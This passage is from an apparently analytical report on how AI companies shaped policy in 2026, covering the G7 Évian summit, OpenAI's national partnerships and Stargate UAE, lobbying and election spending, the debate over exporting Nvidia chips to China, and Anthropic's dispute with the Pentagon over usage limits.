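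Brookings would accept the executives' offer with two changes. Governments and civil society would take part in writing the standards, and the standards would be enforceable and would cover how the companies behave in the market as well as technical matters. Its best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force has no power to punish anyone directly, but banks shy away from a country on its blacklist. (The think tank, which discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, also cites the Basel Committee on bank supervision as a creation of the 2008 financial crisis. The committee dates from 1974.)

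The executives' proposal already had a kind of enforcement mechanism, though it was aimed at countries. *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (Axios, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States would lead the work on standards, and that creating them could help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". A government outside the arrangement might then be left without the models. The day before, the leaders had discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models five days before the lunch, so everyone there already knew what losing access meant.

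The governments conceded little at Évian. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, listed nine joint statements from the summit. None was devoted to AI, and the closest concerned children's safety online. Bitter adds that the leaders did agree in principle to share data and evaluations and to work on common methods for assessing models. Macron announced 195 projects worth €64 billion for critical minerals, for which the G7 depends on China, but for AI, where six of the seven members depend on the United States, he announced a ministers' meeting in September to finish designing a "platform for discussion and cooperation".

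### Three kinds of offer

Between summits, the companies deal with governments one at a time. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). The company offers to help build data centres in the host country, supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and public services, and invest in a national start-up fund alongside local investors. In return, the host is to invest in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI runs with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI says that this investment will support American leadership in AI, and that it coordinates the programme with the US government.

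By January 2026, eleven countries had signed up to OpenAI's programme to increase AI use, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. The deals vary. Estonia is putting an educational version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools. South Korea's water authority has discussed a flood-warning system. In Norway, OpenAI is the first customer of a data centre that other companies are building. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the programme and pitches it to officials, many of whom he presumably met while he was a minister.

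Some of these agreements commit the parties to little. In November 2026, Chile's science ministry signed one to explore using AI in its paperwork, train civil servants and mentor start-ups. The memorandum is non-binding, involves no investment or purchases, and leaves the details to be settled later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). It still has the backing of a US Commerce Department programme that helps American AI firms win business abroad. Earlier in the year, the department had invited groups of companies to propose complete export packages, from chips to applications. Approved groups get quicker decisions on export licences and priority for federal credit, according to the law firm Baker Botts. By July, the department had 78 applications (International Trade Administration, 2026, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next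 Steps*).

Google DeepMind's national partnerships focus more on science. Its December 2025 agreement with Britain promised British researchers priority access to its scientific models and an automated laboratory for discovering new materials. It announced a partnership with India two months later. A host country can leave these partnerships more easily than it can give up a data centre, though losing access would disrupt any laboratory that had organised its research around the company's tools.

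Nvidia sells chips that countries can use to build AI at home. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied Washington to allow chip sales to China. He also told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. Governments have taken up the idea. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and largest companies. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centres, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

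Nvidia and OpenAI have different interests in sovereign AI. Nvidia sells more chips if every country builds its own system, even a mediocre one. OpenAI gains when countries host its models instead of making their own. A government can play one off against the other to some extent, but both are American companies that need US government permission to export the best hardware.

### Stargate UAE

The largest of these projects outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). During Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a technology partnership and a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster, as the first deal under OpenAI for Countries. The full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the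 UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), so the first gigawatt would use about a twentieth.

OpenAI's Emirati partner is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. This makes the partner hard to distinguish from the host state. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco supplies the networking equipment. SoftBank is also a partner. The first phase costs about $30 billion.

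| Party | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and G42 | Land, power and construction; investment in Stargate's American data centres; an end to AI ties with China | Advanced chips, computing capacity at home, OpenAI's tools for government and industry |
| OpenAI | Its models, and its custom as a user of the cluster | Capacity abroad, a base near large new markets, Gulf money for its American sites |
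| Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco | Equipment and operations | Sales |
| US government | Permission to export the chips | Investment at home, less Chinese technology in the Gulf, a continuing say over the site |

OpenAI estimates that up to half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the cluster. It also promised that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but did not make clear what this would add for people who already had access to the app.

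The project depends on American export licences. Since 2023 the United States has required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE, partly because it feared that Chinese companies would obtain or rent them there. The May 2025 announcements did not remove that requirement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that it met security and reporting conditions. At roughly 2 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, or about a third of the power needed for the cluster's first 200-megawatt stage. American partners can obtain their own licences, so the total may be higher, but the US government will have to make new licensing decisions as the campus grows.

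The plan changed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 and Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base and its American troops, as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that by September officials were planning to spread the later phases around the country, put some facilities underground or inside mountains, and add air defences, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 replied that work was proceeding as planned. In late October it still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

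OpenAI's relationship with Abu Dhabi now extends well beyond construction. On 2 November 2026, after Altman met the crown prince, the emirate signed four agreements with the company covering government services, energy, investment and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). In the government's first pilot of what it calls machine-readable government, AI helps check applications to import food, while officials keep the final decision (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, 2026). Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing taking a share in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). A round of that size could make OpenAI about as dependent on Abu Dhabi's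 money as Abu Dhabi is on OpenAI's models.

The US government seems to have been more of a geopolitical actor in this deal than OpenAI. The clause that most clearly changed relations between states was the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China. The UAE made that promise in exchange for American technology, which only the US government could license. If OpenAI had refused to take part, Microsoft could probably have replaced it, since it already had data centres in the country and a stake in G42. Altman did have a real but modest choice, because he could pick the UAE as the first partner in a programme that promised "democratic AI".

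OpenAI's choice to work with the UAE is open to criticism because its definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies whose voters cannot remove the rulers. Two months before the November agreements, Anthropic had linked Emirati officials to a network of fake influencers. OpenAI can reply that the UAE was going to acquire AI from someone, and that American partners at least bring American conditions. That argument supports keeping China out better than it supports the word "democratic", because none of the published terms gives Emiratis any control over how their government uses the system.

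### Is a data centre like an oil field?

The Gulf has been through something like this before. In 1933, Saudi Arabia had oil and no means of getting it out, so it gave a concession to Standard Oil of California, whose local venture became Aramco. The Americans brought the geologists, the rigs and the buyers. By the end of 1950 the king had secured half the profits, and between 1973 and 1980 the Saudi state bought the company in stages. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called the general pattern an obsolescing bargain. A foreign company can dictate terms before it invests, but once it has spent its money on wells it can't take home, the host has more bargaining power.

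There are good reasons to doubt that Stargate UAE will follow the path of Saudi oil and lead to an Emirati AI industry free of foreign control. Saudi Arabia owned the oil and could sell it to anyone once it had learned to produce it. Abu Dhabi owns the land, buildings and electricity, but the valuable parts, the models and chips, come from America and go out of date. OpenAI replaces its models every few months. The chips lose most of their value within perhaps five years, and each new generation needs another licence. Much of the money sunk into the site is also Emirati, so Vernon's bargain may run in the other direction, with the host having more to lose from a quarrel as the campus grows. G42's chief executive hopes to make AI services an Emirati export, but on present terms those exports would depend on American chips and models.

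In a dispute, the host would still have a working computing centre on its own soil, and could use it to run open-weight models that are only months behind the best. Saudi Aramco had trained Saudi engineers and managers for decades before the state took over, which suggests that skills matter as much as ownership. In twenty years, whether Emirati staff have learned to train models or only to maintain the centre may matter more than who owns it.

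The companies argue that the oil comparison is mistaken, because most countries have no AI equivalent of an oil field to give away. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a forum in Malaysia that the programme helps countries determine their own future when most cannot afford to create home-grown competitors, as Fortune (2025) reports. This argument is strong for small states such as Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people and was never going to train a frontier model. Without an agreement, Estonian pupils would probably still use ChatGPT, on whatever terms OpenAI offers the public, and their government would have no say in how. A negotiated contract therefore gives the state more control than it would otherwise have.

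A local data centre can also keep data under local law and allows a government to physically inspect the site. But American courts can order American companies to hand over data that they store abroad, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Norway does not stop a company from withdrawing its model. The practical test for a host is how hard it would be to leave. Chile could drop its memorandum tomorrow and carry on with its national AI plan of 177 actions across 14 ministries, whereas a country that had rebuilt its permits, tax office and schools around one supplier would need years to leave.

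### What middle powers can bargain with

Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers, meaning countries with some influence in world affairs but less than the United States or China, must be "at the table" or end up "on the menu". Newman answers that technology companies reached the table first, and that the United States and China dominate AI development, with middle powers playing only a small part. Events at Évian partly support this, because Altman could get a meeting with almost any leader he wanted. But Canada was there too, and it lacked a frontier model rather than a seat.

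Early in June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. On his way to the G7 summit in Évian, Carney spoke of the need to "build out and diversify". *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Cohere, which had already bought the German developer Aleph Alpha, went to the summit to promote a scheme in which G7 countries and companies would own their models, data and computing power. The European Commission published its own package that month. None of these plans requires a model as good as OpenAI's. A model that is a year behind is good enough for most government paperwork, and having one in reserve helps a country negotiate better terms for a leading one. An older model is much less useful for cyber defence, where the newest model may find flaws that it misses.

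Middle powers could also bargain with what they already make. The Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms dominate the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking. American AI companies cannot expand without these suppliers. One argument is that the suppliers' home countries should therefore negotiate together, asking for guaranteed access to frontier models in exchange for continued supply. Withholding such supplies can be effective. China still cannot buy ASML's best machines because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused to license their export.

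That example also shows the plan's weakness, because Washington got the Dutch to act. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source from a subsidiary in San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over some foreign products that rely on its technology. An AI company can also switch off a model in an afternoon, while a ban on new lithography machines would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal and leave the others to face retaliation. A chokepoint is probably most useful as a threat. The suppliers' governments might get a clause on notice periods or continuity of service into their contracts because both sides know how much damage an open fight would do.

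### How new is this?

Much of this, including the Chilean memorandum, is ordinary corporate diplomacy. Oil companies and aircraft makers have long courted monarchs, hired former ministers and signed memoranda that came to nothing, and governments have long promoted their national champions abroad. Technology executives had also proposed rules for states before. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state hacking, and Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry the same year.

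Amodei's proposals at Évian went further. At a lunch attended by the American president, he advised heads of government on which countries should belong to a trading bloc and which rival it should exclude. Arms manufacturers lobby for sales, but they don't usually propose to allied leaders how their alliance should be designed. The leaders listened because they thought that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis knew what the next models would be able to do, and they had few other sources for that information.

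AI models are also unusual in how much of a state one supplier can reach, and in how long the supplier stays in control. A country that buys fighter jets depends on the seller for spare parts and software, which gives the seller's government leverage over it, but that dependence does not extend to its schools or food imports. OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi cover both teaching and the processing of food imports, using models that the company can alter at any time. A ministry might not notice that a new version had become more cautious about some questions, or worse at Arabic, unless its own staff tested for such changes.

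## How do AI executives shape their own government's security policy?

OpenAI can equip a data centre in Abu Dhabi only if the US Commerce Department approves the chip exports. American AI companies need similar permission for much of what they offer abroad, so the US government matters more to them than any other. Their leaders try to influence it through private access to officials, public argument, money, and staff who move between companies and government.

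### Access, argument and staff

Private access is the hardest of these to observe. American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not who met whom or what they said. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman's meetings with the administration in the summer of 2026 were mainly about the capabilities of Astra, OpenAI's next family of models. That gave officials a good reason to see him, whatever they thought of his politics.

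The executives also make their case in public, in long essays, newspaper articles and speeches. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* suggests a cynical reason for doing so. A company can propose sweeping policies it knows Congress won't pass and later claim it warned everyone.

AI companies hire people who know how government works. Sarah Heck, who runs public policy at Anthropic, worked on the National Security Council staff under President Obama. OpenAI's Chris Lehane is a veteran political operative, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. People also move from the industry into government. Michael Kratsios left Scale AI, which prepares training data, to run the White House science office in 2025. That June the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer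 and Meta's chief technology officer. These moves show that people in the companies and the government know each other well, but not that the moves changed any particular decision. A former official may be useful to a company mainly for knowing whom to contact in government.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures summarized in Norwegian in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger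 på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending.

At July's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in as much revenue in about half an hour as they spent on lobbying in those six months.

Election spending is much larger and goes mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, one of two rival networks, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,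 with his wife Anna. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given $40 million to an associated group, Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Earle calls the group a super PAC and reports that it passed $3 million to a committee backing a congressional candidate, but Sledge calls it a nonprofit and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the company's money on elections. Both could be right about the money if the $3 million came from other donors.

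Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in a Democratic primary against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without obviously gaining a friendlier congressman. Its largest general-election spending was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in November. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

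Winning seats may not have been the main purpose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) says that cryptocurrency super PACs give small sums to sure winners, which rewards friends and gives the PACs a high success rate. White argues that much of their power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of being the next target. A legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might drop an AI bill, and no filing would record it. But that fear depends on the committees' reputation for winning, which the 2026 results damaged.

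### Should Nvidia sell its chips to China?

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the limits. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia from 1993 until November 2026, spent months lobbying for permission to sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. After a 2025 summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow the sales, and in January 2026 the government began considering applications case by case, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

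In return, the US government would take 25% of the revenue. It collects the money as a tariff, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the duty, and then on to China.

Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* (Barry, 2026) sets out the reasoning before criticising it. By this argument, Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will build on Huawei's chips and release open-weight models designed for them. Much of the developing world will adopt both, and the United States will keep only the markets in rich countries. Huang also said that China already has enough computing power for whatever it intends to do, so a few more sales would not change the strategic balance.

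The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a country with all the chips it needs has less reason to depend on Nvidia. Barry, who invests in defence technology, adds that the memory chips Huang said China has are several generations old. He accepts that China may eventually make its own equivalents, but thinks export controls still delay this. He also thinks Huang avoided the question of what a seller owes the country whose security its products affect.

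Amodei argued the opposite at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, calling the H200 decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). He said that the United States was many years ahead in chipmaking and that the heads of Chinese AI companies themselves said the embargo was holding them back. The nuclear comparison is poor because an H200 also runs shopping recommendations and medical software. His point about Chinese executives is stronger because they have little reason to exaggerate the embargo's effect, except perhaps to get it lifted.

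Each man was arguing for his own company's interest. Nvidia wanted the sales and wanted to keep developers from getting used to a competitor's chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, some of whom give away models nearly as good as its own, so controls that slow them down protect its prices. Fewer chips for China could also mean more for American buyers. But Amodei was criticising Nvidia only two months after it had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Barry says Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but notes that a reputation for refusing such business may be worth money too.

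Huang won the permission, but large sales were slow to follow because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, on condition that most of their allowance of up to 100,000 chips each stayed outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. By November, around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, and China had not yet let them in.

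American policy then hardened. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang's position on exports suited Nvidia's interests.

Four days later the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy. Data centres in other countries now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. It could cost Nvidia far more than the H200 trade was bringing in. The investment bank Jefferies estimates a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis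 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the H200 to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. The US still permits the sales, so for now Nvidia is declining to use a permission it spent months seeking.

Congress may go further. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Lawmakers had begun trying to add such measures in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), so the scandal over Huang cannot be their only cause. The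 bills were not yet law in early December.

### The manifestos of 2026

In June, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis jointly called for laws to stop people using AI to make biological weapons. They warned that AI systems already "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions, Semafor reported. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law. Trump signed the order on voluntary pre-release checks around that time, but his administration had been drafting one since at least May, so the joint call is unlikely to have caused it.

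By mid-July all three had also published detailed proposals for regulating frontier models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that each wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release and the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should have the final say.

- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.
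- Hassabis wanted a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory.
- Altman wanted the international forum he had proposed at Évian to certify countries as well as companies, and to use access to models and markets to make them comply.

None of these had become law by the White House accord in September. Federal review of new models remained officially voluntary, and in early November the administration was refusing to disclose how it worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The companies got the outside testing they had asked for, but without the public standards or independent body that were meant to come with it.

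Critics on the right and left suspect the companies' motives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security staff that a certification system would require and that start-ups lack. This worry is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. In a conservative column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that the term is too kind because the big companies would have created the rules themselves. The criticism has force against licensing schemes that cover everyone, but less against these proposals, which apply to a handful of very expensive models. Developers of open models could still find the tests hard to meet.

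The executives disagreed about open-weight models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed at frontier level. On 24 July Huang published a defence of open models, arguing that they give American developers and security teams more tools. He also persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting them. Three days later Amodei called for compulsory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), but not a ban on open weights. Zuckerberg replied the next day that spreading AI widely is itself a safeguard, because it keeps a few companies and governments from controlling it.

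The dispute ran into August. OpenAI signed Huang's letter even though it sells closed models. Its researchers also helped shape a petition, signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, that asked governments to build the means to slow AI development if it escapes human control. Washington has imposed no general limit on publishing model weights, so Huang and Zuckerberg have kept the policy they wanted. In November, after Megaspeed had become a scandal, Amodei got something closer to what he had demanded on chips.

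### The race with China

Huang cites a race with China to argue for selling it chips, while Amodei cites the same race to argue for withholding them. Leading the Future's allies cite it to oppose regulation, and OpenAI cites it to support American-led standards. Invoking the race cannot settle which of these incompatible policies is right. Each policy also depends on a further claim, for example about whether chip sales make China dependent or whether safety tests slow American companies enough to matter.

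The claim that the United States is in an AI race with China is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that without action the United States would probably lose its AI leadership to China within a decade. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, written before Trump returned to office, argues that the industry used this warning to resist regulation. Its best evidence is that Meta put more than $85 million into a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", and that Andreessen said officials who favoured regulating AI changed their tone once he mentioned China. Andreessen has an interest in making the argument sound effective, but he was describing conversations he took part in.

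There is good evidence that the competition is close. Kimi K3 showed that a Chinese company could reach the frontier, or come near it, despite four years of chip controls. It is less clear what the Chinese government is trying to win. A government that put the fastest possible AI progress above everything else would probably not have left 600,000 H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. That is also a form of competition, but it is a slow one, and it undermines Huang's hope that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. (Beijing could afford to be patient partly because Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad, which the November rule is meant to stop.)

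The critics' strongest point is that racing can create the danger it is supposed to avert. If each side cuts safety work because it expects the other to, both end up with riskier systems. Most of the progress comes from companies competing for customers, so the executives who describe the race are also driving it. They can reply that no single company or country can end the race by stopping. Amodei proposes slowing the other side with chip controls. That works only if the United States uses the extra time for safety, and no American law requires it to.

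### Why influence is hard to prove

A policy may match an executive's request because officials already wanted it. On 21 May 2026 the White House postponed an order on reviewing new models, and Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to American leadership in AI. Barry calls this nearly a word-for-word echo of Huang. But many people in Washington were already making the same argument, and Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews within weeks.

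The evidence for Huang's personal effect on chip exports is better, because part of it comes from Trump. In August 2025, Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue in exchange for letting Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip, to China, and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. It is unclear whether Trump would have allowed sales of the H200 without Huang, since Trump was also negotiating a trade truce with Xi.

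Officials may also go easy on a company for reasons of their own, not only because of lobbying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The rule that followed was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, normally writes such rules itself.

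The table lists some successes and failures. The first case is from the Cold War, when J. Fred Bucy, president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led a Pentagon advisory panel on exports.

| What executives asked for | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bucy, 1976: control key technologies, not finished products | Congress adopted most of it in 1979 | The Pentagon had sought the advice |
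| Huang, 2025: allow H200 sales to China | Trump agreed | Trade talks with Xi; the 25% payment |
| Amodei, January 2026: reverse that decision | Trump kept it | The same trade talks |
| Amodei, July 2026: tighten chip controls | A stricter rule in November | The Megaspeed scandal; pressure from Congress |
| Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, 2026: outside testing under a formal body | Voluntary reviews, no such body | Officials' own fears about hacking |
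| Leading the Future: a national law overriding state AI laws | Repeated failure in Congress | Public hostility to AI; support for state laws |

Bucy's success is the easiest to trace because he gave his advice in a published report that people could compare with the law. Most of what Huang told Trump is not on record.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The study is a good guide to what well-placed people have noticed, but it did not test whether the companies' influence changed any particular policy.

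*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) used a stronger design, though it was published well before the present AI industry existed. It covered 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, drawing on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials and using public documents to follow each issue for up to four years. Policy on most of the issues did not change, and the side with more money was not much more likely to win. The book argues that this is because existing policy already reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, and defending it is far easier than changing it.

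If that still holds, Huang's H200 permission is more impressive than it looks, because he overturned an existing restriction. The companies that oppose federal AI regulation have had an easier job, because they only needed Congress not to act, and it might not have acted anyway.

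## Who prevails when an AI company and its government disagree?

Huang, Amodei and Altman spent much of 2026 trying to persuade officials, but twice that year the conflict between Anthropic and the US government went beyond persuasion. In February the company refused a contract term the Pentagon insisted on, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and the company complied the same day.

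### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The military's version of the model, Claude Gov, had looser rules than the public product. Agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyber attacks, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that fire without human involvement.

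These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required that wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exceptions. Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do.

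The Pentagon had practical objections. The terms "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon" are both imprecise, and officials thought it unworkable to argue over individual cases with a vendor, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Michael later told the court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He was also disturbed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. A commander could still reasonably worry about a supplier who asks such questions, though Michael did not identify anything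 Anthropic had done to stop the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that the company was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that the government needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

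At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering the company a deal when Hegseth made the announcement. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers.

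If the source is right, the argument over surveillance was about a real practice. American agencies can often buy data from brokers that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and a promise to use Claude only lawfully would permit that.

### OpenAI's agreement

On the evening of 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement respected OpenAI's own bans on domestic mass surveillance and on leaving the use of force to machines. The excerpts OpenAI published were weaker than he made them sound, because they allowed all lawful purposes and then listed the laws and Pentagon policies that already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had wanted its two exceptions to apply even to uses the law allowed.

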